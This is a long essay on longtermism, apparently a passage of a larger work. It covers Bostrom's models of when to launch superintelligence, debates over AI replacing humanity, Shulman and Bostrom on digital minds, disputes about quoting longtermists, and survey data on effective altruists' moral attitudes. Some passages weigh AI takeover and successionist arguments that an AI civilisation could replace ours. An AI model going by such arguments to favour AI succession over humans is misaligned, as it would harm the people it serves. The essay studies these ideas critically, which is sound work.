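3. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

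The 97% figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and it depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

A more realistic model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if we launched today, and *r* the rate at which that risk falls. The best time to wait is then

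*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of the results in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
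| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about two percentage points of risk. In that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so about 2% of the population lose their chance of a very long life by waiting. The gain and the loss are almost equal, which is why the best wait is so short.

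But that 2.5% is much too high for the next few years. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, while the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is too high because the model gives everyone the same constant death rate, when most people die old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population would age in the meantime, but even a 1% death rate gives a wait of more than eight years.

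The results also depend on what people value. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research achieves nothing. In the basic model, the best choice is then to launch now. If people discount later years of their lives by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If they also expect life after launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again.

Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner. Hurrying could then look like a way to help people who suffer today, which is the opposite of what critics of longtermism usually have in mind.

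A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone in the hospital, including the visitors, without their consent, because the average person there stands to gain. At a 20% risk of killing everyone, the expected toll is 1.6 billion deaths. The people launching it would be imposing that risk on everyone else, even if they cared only about those alive now.

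The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also judge the risk by their own interests rather than humanity's. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research advances fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. He warns that pauses could backfire by driving work into secret or military programmes, or by requiring so much enforcement that the world became more totalitarian. He says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

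### Replies to Bostrom

Commenters on the web forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

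Another commenter said that Bostrom had overlooked outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. In the simple model, if the bad outcome were 1,400 years of life as miserable as the good outcome is happy, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the paper, he suggests that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in an argument about what people lose by waiting.

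Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people whose lives are at stake, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from faster AI development than they do. But he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Whether delay protects the future or only our species

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a different objection to the case for delay. He thinks the argument about losing a vast future works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could end civilisation for good, whereas AIs that wiped us out might build their own. If their lives were as valuable as ours, most of the value of the future would survive.

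Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But with the far future out of the comparison, he thinks the choice depends on how the gamble on AI looks to people alive today. In his view, someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has good reason to want faster AI, while someone who puts it above 50% has good reason to want delay.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, would suffer, or would care less than humans about well-being. But he complains that longtermists seldom make this argument, and he suspects that they simply prefer their own species. One critic answered that anyone who claims an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours needs evidence. Barnett replied that the claim that it would be less valuable needs just as much.

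Barnett is right that longtermists need an argument here, but his conclusion holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. If an AI takeover would reduce the expected value of the future by just 1%, then on Bostrom's 2003 figures, a delay of 100,000 years would be worth it to cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and the interests of people alive today would hardly affect the calculation.

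By the same arithmetic, if the AI civilisation looked 1% better than ours, the total view would imply that we should hasten the takeover, a conclusion successionists might welcome. Two people who agree about population ethics and the size of the future could still want opposite policies because they disagree about what it is like to be an AI.

A company that slows its own research withholds help from people who need cures, but a government that bans the research also stops others from helping them, which needs a stronger justification. The government may well have one, since patients have no right to a cure that puts everyone else's life at risk.

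### Sharing resources with digital minds

People could also lose out to new kinds of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defines a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that utilitarianism would require us to sacrifice ourselves to a "utility monster" that gained more from our suffering than we lost.

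Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways. They might need far less energy than a human body, or live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Their designers might also remove the boredom and hunger that limit our pleasures. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

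Ordinary political principles could then harm us. If digital minds copied themselves rapidly and had an equal right to a basic income, the payments would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If they could vote, they would control the government.

Shulman and Bostrom write that "from a simple utilitarian perspective", and assuming that everyone complies, we ought to give super-beneficiaries everything and "let humanity perish" once we are no longer useful. That is their account of what a theory implies, not their advice. They compare three policies:

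- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom say that from an ordinary human perspective, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A. They therefore find it attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely.

The second figure depends on their assumption that digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, humanity's 0.01% would be a hundred times everything it owns today. If wealth didn't grow at all, someone living on $20,000 a year would have $2 a year. Quoting the split without this assumption makes the proposal sound like a plan to starve people, but those who rely on the assumption should explain what happens if digital minds arrive before the wealth does.

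Shulman and Bostrom recognise that a fair division is easier to describe than to maintain. Digital minds would outnumber and outpace humans, and could change the rules. One suggestion is to create digital minds that want to protect humans, though this raises the question of whether engineering someone's consent is acceptable.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper it discusses conflates two threats. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or a great many might together outweigh us. Someone who refuses to add up small claims can answer the second threat if each mind has little at stake, but not the first, where a single being stands to lose far more than we do.

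People who chose to give up their wealth for digital minds would not have been wronged, but a government that seized what they needed to live would harm them directly. Creating such minds without a reliable way to protect humans would put everyone at risk, and longtermism bears most on this decision. Once the minds exist, their claims are present claims, so someone who cares only about the present would have to take them just as seriously.

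### Policies that serve both present and future people

AI safety research could help people alive today even if no one considered later generations. Suppose, in Bostrom's model, that launching AI today carries a 50% risk. If research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, the best plan is to wait only 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. Faster safety research would give people cures sooner and make them much less likely to die from the launch.

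Longtermists and people focused on the present can also agree on preparing for pandemics, preventing a permanent tyranny and avoiding the creation of digital minds that suffer. Both can support a short pause before releasing a dangerous system, though longtermists will usually want a longer one.

The interests of people alive today differ most clearly over how to spend this year's budget. GiveWell notes that more than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes. Better AI safety might one day save a child who survives, but it can't help one who dies of malaria before then.

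## Establishing what longtermist authors endorse

A policy that results in deaths today may follow from longtermism even if no longtermist has recommended it. Much of the dispute over what longtermists accept has been about a few sentences by two philosophers. Critics find these sentences appalling, while defenders say the critics have taken them out of context.

### How to attribute a view fairly

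A philosopher who writes, "If only total happiness matters, we should replace humans with happier machines," is stating what a theory implies. She may reject the theory, and may even mean the sentence as an objection to it. A critic who reports that she wants to replace humanity is presenting the implication as her opinion. If the critic adds that she would therefore kill anyone who resisted, that is the critic's own inference, and it needs premises that the philosopher may not accept.

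A fair reader therefore looks for the assumptions behind a sentence and for what the author goes on to recommend. An author who introduces a theory with an "if" but later uses it to give unconditional advice is responsible for that advice. Critics may also draw inferences, since showing that a view has terrible implications is a standard way to argue against it, but they have to distinguish the author's words from their own conclusions.

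### Past catastrophes as ripples

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, lists disasters that people have learned to cope with, including Chernobyl, the two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. He grants that they are tragic for those immediately affected, but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they did not significantly change how much people have suffered or enjoyed life overall, or decide humanity's long-term future.

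Bostrom asserts this in his own voice, without making it conditional on utilitarianism. However, a page or so earlier he calls a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, "extremely horrible events", and he warns that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. So he is comparing the size of these disasters with the whole of human history. He does not claim that the deaths were unimportant, and nothing in the passage permits causing more of them.

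The comparison is still doubtful. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and Bostrom offers no evidence that the war made no significant difference to total suffering. He returned to the idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), where he observes that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show up on a graph of world population. But a population graph only counts people, so a famine that everyone survived would not show up on it.

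A longtermist could also reject the sentence on longtermist grounds. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) uses "ripple effects" to mean consequences that keep spreading for centuries, which is almost the opposite of what Bostrom means by ripples. He counts the writing of the US Constitution as an event that changed the world's long-run trajectory. By that standard, World War II, which led to new constitutions in Germany and Japan, was probably more than a ripple in Bostrom's sense.

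### Tiny reductions in risk

Bostrom's best-known calculation needs more careful handling because he says beforehand that he will not try to settle which moral theory is right. He asks readers to assume a simple version of the total view.

He conservatively estimates 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save an expected 100 million lives.

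He also considers a much larger figure of 10⁵² lives, which assumes digital minds, and gives it a 1% chance of being correct. He writes that a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs give 10³⁰. The error understates his claim by a factor of ten billion without changing his argument, which is a good reason to be wary of arguments that use such numbers.

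Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than the direct benefit of saving a billion lives. In a note, he warns of unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. He is describing what a simplified theory implies, so a critic who presents the comparison as his settled opinion overstates his position.

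But Bostrom then gives advice. He says these considerations suggest that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, and that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Critics can fairly say that he recommends withholding help from less efficient causes, but he does not recommend injuring anyone. His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He describes it as a rule of thumb because "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe".

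A less famous sentence in the same paper sounds closer to what critics fear. Bostrom writes that "a temporary dip in short-term welfare" might be well worth it if humanity then realised its potential slightly more efficiently. He doesn't explain until the next subsection that he has been writing from a utilitarian perspective, and saying so first could have prevented some misunderstanding. The surrounding discussion is mostly about civilisations with far more advanced technology, so the welfare in question may not be ours.

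### Preemptive force

The most important passage on direct harm is Bostrom's defence of preemptive war. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Designs for self-replicating robots that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, and defences against them will take much longer to develop. Most countries agree to regulate the machines, but a few refuse.

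If persuasion fails, Bostrom thinks the others must use or threaten force. He writes that a preemptive strike is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated" when inaction would probably lead to existential catastrophe. He adds that the attackers should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the people of the country they attack.

kbog (2020), in *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, defends Bostrom against a commenter who accused longtermist philosophers of promoting preemptive nuclear strikes. kbog is right that Bostrom does not promote them, since he never specifies nuclear weapons. Yet he does endorse, in his own voice, an attack that could easily kill people who had harmed nobody.

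You don't have to be a longtermist to agree with Bostrom. If the robots had a 50% chance of killing everyone, doing nothing would have cost about three billion expected lives in 2002, without counting any future people. We should worry about how confident a government would have to be. A year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom warned that "speculative risk-mongering could be exploited to rationalize self-serving aggressive action".

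### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

Beckstead argues that we judge good deeds mostly by their short-run, predictable benefits. When someone cures a child's blindness, we think of the child's better life. But the child may also grow up to be more productive, the parents may have more free time, and the people they affect may affect others in turn. If these effects last long enough, they may matter more than the cure itself.

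Because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive, he now finds it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He asserts this tentatively, as his own view. His claim is about what the survivors would go on to contribute, and he does not say that anyone's life has less worth in itself.

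Beckstead also limits "important" to how good the consequences are, and sets aside questions of justice and of how much the present generation must sacrifice. He says he does not have great confidence even in his main thesis.

"Other things being equal" leaves out the cost of saving a life. If it costs $4,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, saving the life in the rich country would have to be more than 250 times as important to be the better use of money. A donor could therefore agree with Beckstead and still buy bednets. But Beckstead doesn't estimate how much the ripple effects differ, so his argument doesn't rule out a ratio above 250. When saving either person would cost the same, his reasoning favours the richer one.

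He had reason to be suspicious of this conclusion. A chapter of the dissertation is about how biased moral judgments can be, and how often people have accepted social practices that later seemed absurd. When someone at an American university argues that lives in countries like America matter more, the argument deserves an especially careful check.

Two of his other examples, hospice care and anaesthetics for animals, have more to do with suffering. He suggests that both arguably have much smaller ripple effects than improving people's computers. He calls these toy examples, but his remarks on factory farming are sincere. He now considers reducing suffering on factory farms much less important, compared with other things, than he used to, because he thinks it does very little to shape the far future. That passage is good evidence that longtermist reasoning can lead people to care less about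 present suffering.

Beckstead acknowledges in his outline *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that if we significantly relax his premises, other priorities, "such as developing world health, become more pressing".

Two months after the dissertation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013). It includes the claim that changing humanity's trajectory can have vastly more expected value than "merely proximate benefits", such as saving 20 wild animals. That wording comes from the interviewer's summary before a question, so critics who quote it as Beckstead's would be misattributing it.

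### Torres and Balwit

Torres used several of these passages in two 2021 essays, one in Current Affairs and one in Aeon. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres replied almost line by line, and each identified real mistakes in the other's writing.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (Balwit 2021) starts with Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Torres had quoted this without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians", and Balwit is right that the omission misrepresents Bostrom. Torres answered that the target was a view and not Bostrom personally, but then the missing words matter even more, because they identify the view.

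Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres omitted the next sentence, where Bostrom says of an existential catastrophe and a mere collapse of civilisation that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit is right again, because that sentence directly addresses the accusation of callousness. Torres replied that the sentence has no influence on the rest of Bostrom's work. That is a fair point about Bostrom's priorities, since under maxipok any outcome without an existential catastrophe counts as "OK", including a collapse from which humanity recovers.

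Torres quoted Beckstead accurately, including the words "other things being equal." Balwit objects that Torres relied on three sentences from a 198-page thesis, and describes those sentences as philosophical exploration without clear practical consequences. But Beckstead placed them in a section on why his question is practically significant, and Torres is right that they follow from Beckstead's argument, given his assumptions about innovation and productivity.

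Torres went much further, claiming that the lines could show that longtermism supports white supremacy. Beckstead's reasoning is not about race, and it would favour Japan and South Korea too. kbog points out that hundreds of millions of people put their own country first and very few become racial supremacists. Torres appeals to how scholars use the term, but most magazine readers will take it as an accusation of racism, which the lines do not support. The fairer complaint, which some effective altruists also made, is that Beckstead gives a reason to help people who already have the most.

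Balwit complains that Torres quoted Häggström's story about bombing Germany in a way that makes Häggström look like an opponent of longtermism. Torres is right about that quotation, because by Balwit's own account, Torres told readers that Häggström otherwise tends to speak favourably of longtermism.

Balwit misattributes views as well. Balwit says Torres equates not calling climate change an existential risk with not caring about it at all. Torres denies this, and the closest words Balwit quotes are that we "ought not to worry much" about smaller problems. Balwit also says Torres argues that all longtermists are utilitarians, but a commenter pointed out that Torres had written that effective altruism is "deeply utilitarian, at least in practice".

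They also disagree about what longtermists mean by humanity's "potential". Torres thinks it includes transforming ourselves with technology and settling space. Balwit answers that Bostrom and Ord only want to keep such choices open. That fits the sentences Balwit discusses, but Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By that definition, a peaceful world that chose to stay permanently at today's level of technology would be an existential catastrophe, however happy its people were.

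Torres's reading therefore describes Bostrom much better than it describes longtermists in general. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denies that they apply to newer work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. *Remarks about longtermism* argues that Torres mistakes one kind of technological utopianism for longtermism itself, though it concedes that some early proponents overemphasized such ideas.

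### The limits that authors set

Greaves and MacAskill write that they believe strong longtermism is "of the utmost importance", and that much of what society prioritises would change if people adopted it. Balwit understates this commitment by describing them as working through the implications of total utilitarianism before relaxing that assumption. However, they do not assume consequentialism, and their principle about high stakes holds only where no serious side-constraint applies.

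In *The Precipice*, Ord warns people who work on existential risk against fanaticism and reminds them that safeguarding the future is not humanity's only priority. He also tells them never to act without integrity, however much is at stake, because one person's misconduct could damage everything the work is meant to achieve. This reason is partly strategic, and it would not explain why a crime that nobody ever discovered was wrong.

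In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. "Plausibly" makes the second claim weaker than a flat prohibition. In *A personal statement on FTX*, written after the company collapsed, MacAskill (2022) rejected the idea that the ends justify the means and called it self-deception to believe oneself an exception to ethical norms. The book came out before the collapse, so critics cannot dismiss the book's limits on doing harm as damage control.

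kbog offers longtermists a more general defence, arguing that whether we may harm some people to help others is a question about consequentialism. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five will refuse whether the five live now or in a thousand years, while a strict consequentialist might kill to help people alive today too.

This is correct but incomplete. Threshold deontologists would kill if enough were at stake, and longtermism can make the stakes seem enormous far more often. Someone who would kill one person to save 10,000 may never face such a choice if only present people count, but could face one every week if 10²⁴ future people also count and small probabilities are enough. kbog replies that causing harm is irrational in a society that punishes it. That may restrain a private citizen, but it protects people much less from a government that makes the laws.

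### Crary's objection to the method

Crary (2023) would still object to longtermism even if every longtermist renounced violence. Crary argues that longtermism leaves social and economic structures "critically unexamined", and that it has money and influence because it is compatible with the arrangements that brought us close to catastrophe. Crary thinks effective altruists obstruct people who are fighting to change those arrangements by presenting existing economic tools as a cure for almost everything. Many of these struggles were about securing a just future long before longtermists took up the subject.

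No quotation could settle this, because Crary criticizes longtermists for questions they fail to ask. Balwit unintentionally illustrates the criticism by explaining that longtermists ask "how can we do the most good on the margin?" rather than how society should use all its resources. A donor who considers only where to give the next dollar may never question why one person has so much money to give.

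A longtermist can reply that political change is a good answer to the question about the next dollar. Beckstead includes better political systems and more humanitarian values among the changes that could improve the far future. The difficulty of measuring the benefits of social movements can't be the problem either, because the benefits of AI safety research are also hard to measure and longtermists fund it generously. Crary could answer that this makes the neglect of social movements more suspicious, since wealthy donors tolerate uncertainty about a project that doesn't threaten their wealth.

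That suspicion may be justified, but confirming it would take evidence about funding decisions. Even if rich people like longtermism because it suits them, the argument for it could still be sound. Crary's stronger point is that if the people who make the estimates take current institutions for granted, they may overlook the most valuable options, and the people worst off under those institutions will suffer for the mistake.

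The table sets each author's main thesis beside what they have written about harming people now.

| Author | Thesis held | Stated position on harming people now |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind | Other moral ends matter too; supports force as a last resort against a state whose technology would probably destroy humanity |
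| Beckstead | What matters most, in expectation, is humanity's long-run trajectory | Leaves open how much the present generation must sacrifice |
| Ord | Safeguarding humanity's future is a central priority of our time | Rejects fanaticism and acting without integrity |
| MacAskill | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Doing harm is plausibly wrong even for the best outcome; the ends do not justify the means |
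| Greaves and MacAskill | Far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions | Derive a duty only where no serious side-constraint applies; reject the guillotine |

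## Estimating how many people hold such views

A few philosophers wrote most of the sentences that critics quote. It is hard to count the people who agree with them, because most surveys measure views close to longtermism, not whether people think it justifies suffering today. Someone may want more money for AI safety without thinking about the distant future, or care deeply about the distant future and still refuse to hurt anybody for it.

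### What effective altruists want to fund

The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, and about 1,850 people answered its questions about causes in 2024. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of them rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority. About as many rated global health and poverty that highly.

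Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Everyone | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | – |
| Other causes | 10.0% | – | – |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because Rethink Priorities averaged each row over the people who answered it.

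A strong longtermist would presumably put nearly everything in the first row. The average respondent put about a third there, though a few people gave longtermist causes everything and some gave them nothing. People may also support the causes in this row for different reasons, such as expecting AI to kill their children in the 2030s or hoping to settle the galaxy.

Rethink Priorities also asked more directly whether the effects of our actions on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a claim close to strong longtermism. The average answer was neutral, but answers clustered on either side. The movement seems to contain one camp that broadly accepts the idea and another that rejects it. Average agreement had fallen by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale since 2022.

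AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, found less enthusiasm in its 2024 survey of about 250 active effective altruists. Only about 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was good, and about 35% disagreed. About 25% wanted these causes to be the movement's main focus, and about 45% did not. The respondents had expected their fellow effective altruists to be much keener on longtermist causes.

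A researcher from Rethink Priorities challenged these results in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's write-up. In Rethink Priorities' own data, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among the more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. The commenter also pointed out that the two surveys measured different things. A person can believe that longtermism is true and want to fund AI safety, yet regret that the movement has shifted away from helping the poor.

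The gap probably arises partly because AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers from its effective altruist sample and surveyed them separately. This removed many of the people most likely to favour work on AI.

Neither survey drew a random sample, because nobody has a complete list of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* acknowledges that it is hard to be highly confident that respondents represent the movement. The safest conclusion is that effective altruists disagree about longtermism, and that the most committed members favour longtermist causes more than the rest do.

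### Concern for the far future among Americans

Psychologists have also looked for longtermists in the general public. In *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with a total of 6,866 Americans recruited online. They wrote seven statements about the future, one of which is almost word for word the usual definition of longtermism. In four of the studies, participants rated how much they agreed with each statement as it applied to people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now.

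Most people's concern faded with distance, but some people's stayed high throughout. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) had earlier cited a similar result from a different questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. The share of longtermists depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Share who pass |
|---|---|
| Calls themselves a longtermist after reading a short description | 63% |
| Scores high on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale | Roughly 25% |
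| Shows strong concern for every future generation asked about, up to a million years away | 17–23% |

If a fifth of American adults were longtermists, there would be more than 50 million of them, but fewer than 2,000 people worldwide answered the questions about causes in the effective altruists' survey. The psychologists are clearly measuring something much more common than the view that Greaves and MacAskill defend.

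One reason is that the statements are easy to accept. Few people would deny, for example, that it is important to consider the long-term consequences of what we do. Question order also mattered. In an early study, people who were asked first about generations 10,000 years away gave an average rating of about 6 out of 7, while those who had already rated nearer generations gave about 5.5. The samples were not typical of the country either. In the study that produced the 63% figure, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one.

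In another study, Syropoulos and colleagues gave each participant 100 points of moral concern to divide among family, strangers, nature, future generations and others. Participants who had shown strong concern for every future generation gave those generations an average of 8 points and people close to them 61. The other participants gave 4 and 70. Someone who valued each of 10¹⁴ future people as much as their own sister would not divide the points this way.

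The extra points for the future seem to have come mostly from those that people would otherwise have given their inner circle. The future-minded group gave strangers and other outsiders alive today about as many points (11.5) as everyone else did (10.6). At least in this sample, people who cared more about future generations did not care less about distant people who suffer now.

A final study tested whether people would act on their concern. Participants could complete up to 12 pages of a dull number-spotting task to raise small sums for the Long-Term Future Fund, a longtermist charity. Those with strong concern for all generations completed 3.25 pages on average, compared with 2.08 for the others. The difference is real, but doing about one extra page is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

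### Whether impartial people accept harming others

People who think the future matters are dangerous only if they would also hurt others for its sake, and asking which moral theory they favour is a poor way to find out. In an early survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds chose consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. But the option's wording also covered people who only thought the theory captured the most important considerations. *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism*, an essay on how to define effective altruism, denies that the movement is utilitarian and notes that MacAskill and Ord do not identify as utilitarians.

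Psychologists have a better tool, the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Earlier research measured utilitarian thinking by asking whether people would kill one person to save several. Those who said yes tended to score higher on psychopathy, even though utilitarianism tells us to care about everybody. Kahane and colleagues suspected that such dilemmas capture only half of utilitarianism, so they designed the scale to measure each half separately.

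Five of the nine statements in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should promote everyone's well-being equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. One is that you must give up your own leg if nothing else would save another person's life. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help others. One is that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others, and another is that a short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else would secure the people's well-being. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

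Kahane and colleagues found that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent in the general public. Whether someone would give a kidney to a stranger did not predict whether they would sacrifice a stranger for the greater good. People who worried about future generations tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two were closely associated, which makes sense because a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism as a theory has to accept both.

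The American data show a similar pattern among the public. In a sample of 542, concern for future generations had a correlation of 0.31 with impartial beneficence and 0.01 with instrumental harm, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with strong concern for every generation had the same average score for instrumental harm as everyone else, 3.03 out of 7, which is on the disapproving side. The two halves of the scale had a correlation of 0.33, so they were more closely related than Kahane's team had found. People with a stronger desire to leave a legacy were slightly more accepting of harm, so that desire may be more reason for suspicion than a concern for the happiness of future generations.

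*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary adults of similar backgrounds. The effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. On acceptance of instrumental harm, they scored 0.96 standard deviations above the ordinary adults and 1.18 above the organ donors. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist accepts instrumental harm more readily than about 83% of ordinary adults.

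This result counts against the claim that effective altruists have adopted utilitarianism's impartial concern for others but not its willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Law and colleagues call it striking because the movement's founding texts reject such harm. The organ donors show that the two attitudes can occur separately, even in people who make extreme sacrifices for strangers.

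It is less clear how much harm effective altruists would accept. If the ordinary adults resembled the 542 Americans, whose scores averaged about 3.0 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, the average effective altruist would score about 4.3, barely above the neutral midpoint of 4. Such a person is undecided about harming one innocent to help several, whereas most people are against it. The two statements about harm described above also describe the harm as necessary without specifying its size. Someone thinking of a quarantine could agree with one of them and still be horrified by a killing with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping the far future. The other two statements are harsher, since one is about torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing and the other is about innocent people dying as collateral damage.

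The comparison was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to a prediction beforehand. It did not separate longtermists from people who donate to buy bednets. A donor who cares only about malaria can be a strict utilitarian, while Greaves and MacAskill build their case for longtermism around constraints on harm.

Together, these studies suggest that concern for the future does not by itself make people willing to harm others. That willingness appears among people who have studied moral theory or joined a movement shaped by it. Nobody has shown whether the arguments weaken people's objections to harm or whether people with weaker objections find the arguments more attractive.

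### Utilitarians at AI companies

A small group can matter a great deal if its members make important decisions. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks writes that a large fraction of the people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. He argues that total utilitarianism would recommend letting AIs replace us if they could be far happier and far more numerous than humans.

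He draws part of his evidence from ideas, citing Shulman and Bostrom's paper on digital minds and a distinction sometimes drawn at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford between "x-risk" and "hx-risk". X-risk meant threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, counting AIs as such life, while hx-risk meant threats to humans in particular. A future in which blissful AIs outlived us would be a disaster of the hx-risk kind but hardly of the x-risk kind.

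Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central effective altruist organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on the personality of its AI, used to be married to MacAskill. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists have also held the main leadership positions in alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

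These connections show that the movement has influence at AI companies. They are weak evidence of what anyone there believes, because people can live with or marry someone without adopting their theory of value, and MacAskill does not call himself a utilitarian. AE Studio's second survey, of about 125 alignment researchers, included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The respondents placed less value on compassion than the effective altruists did and leaned more towards liberty, but the survey measured moral foundations and did not test for utilitarianism.

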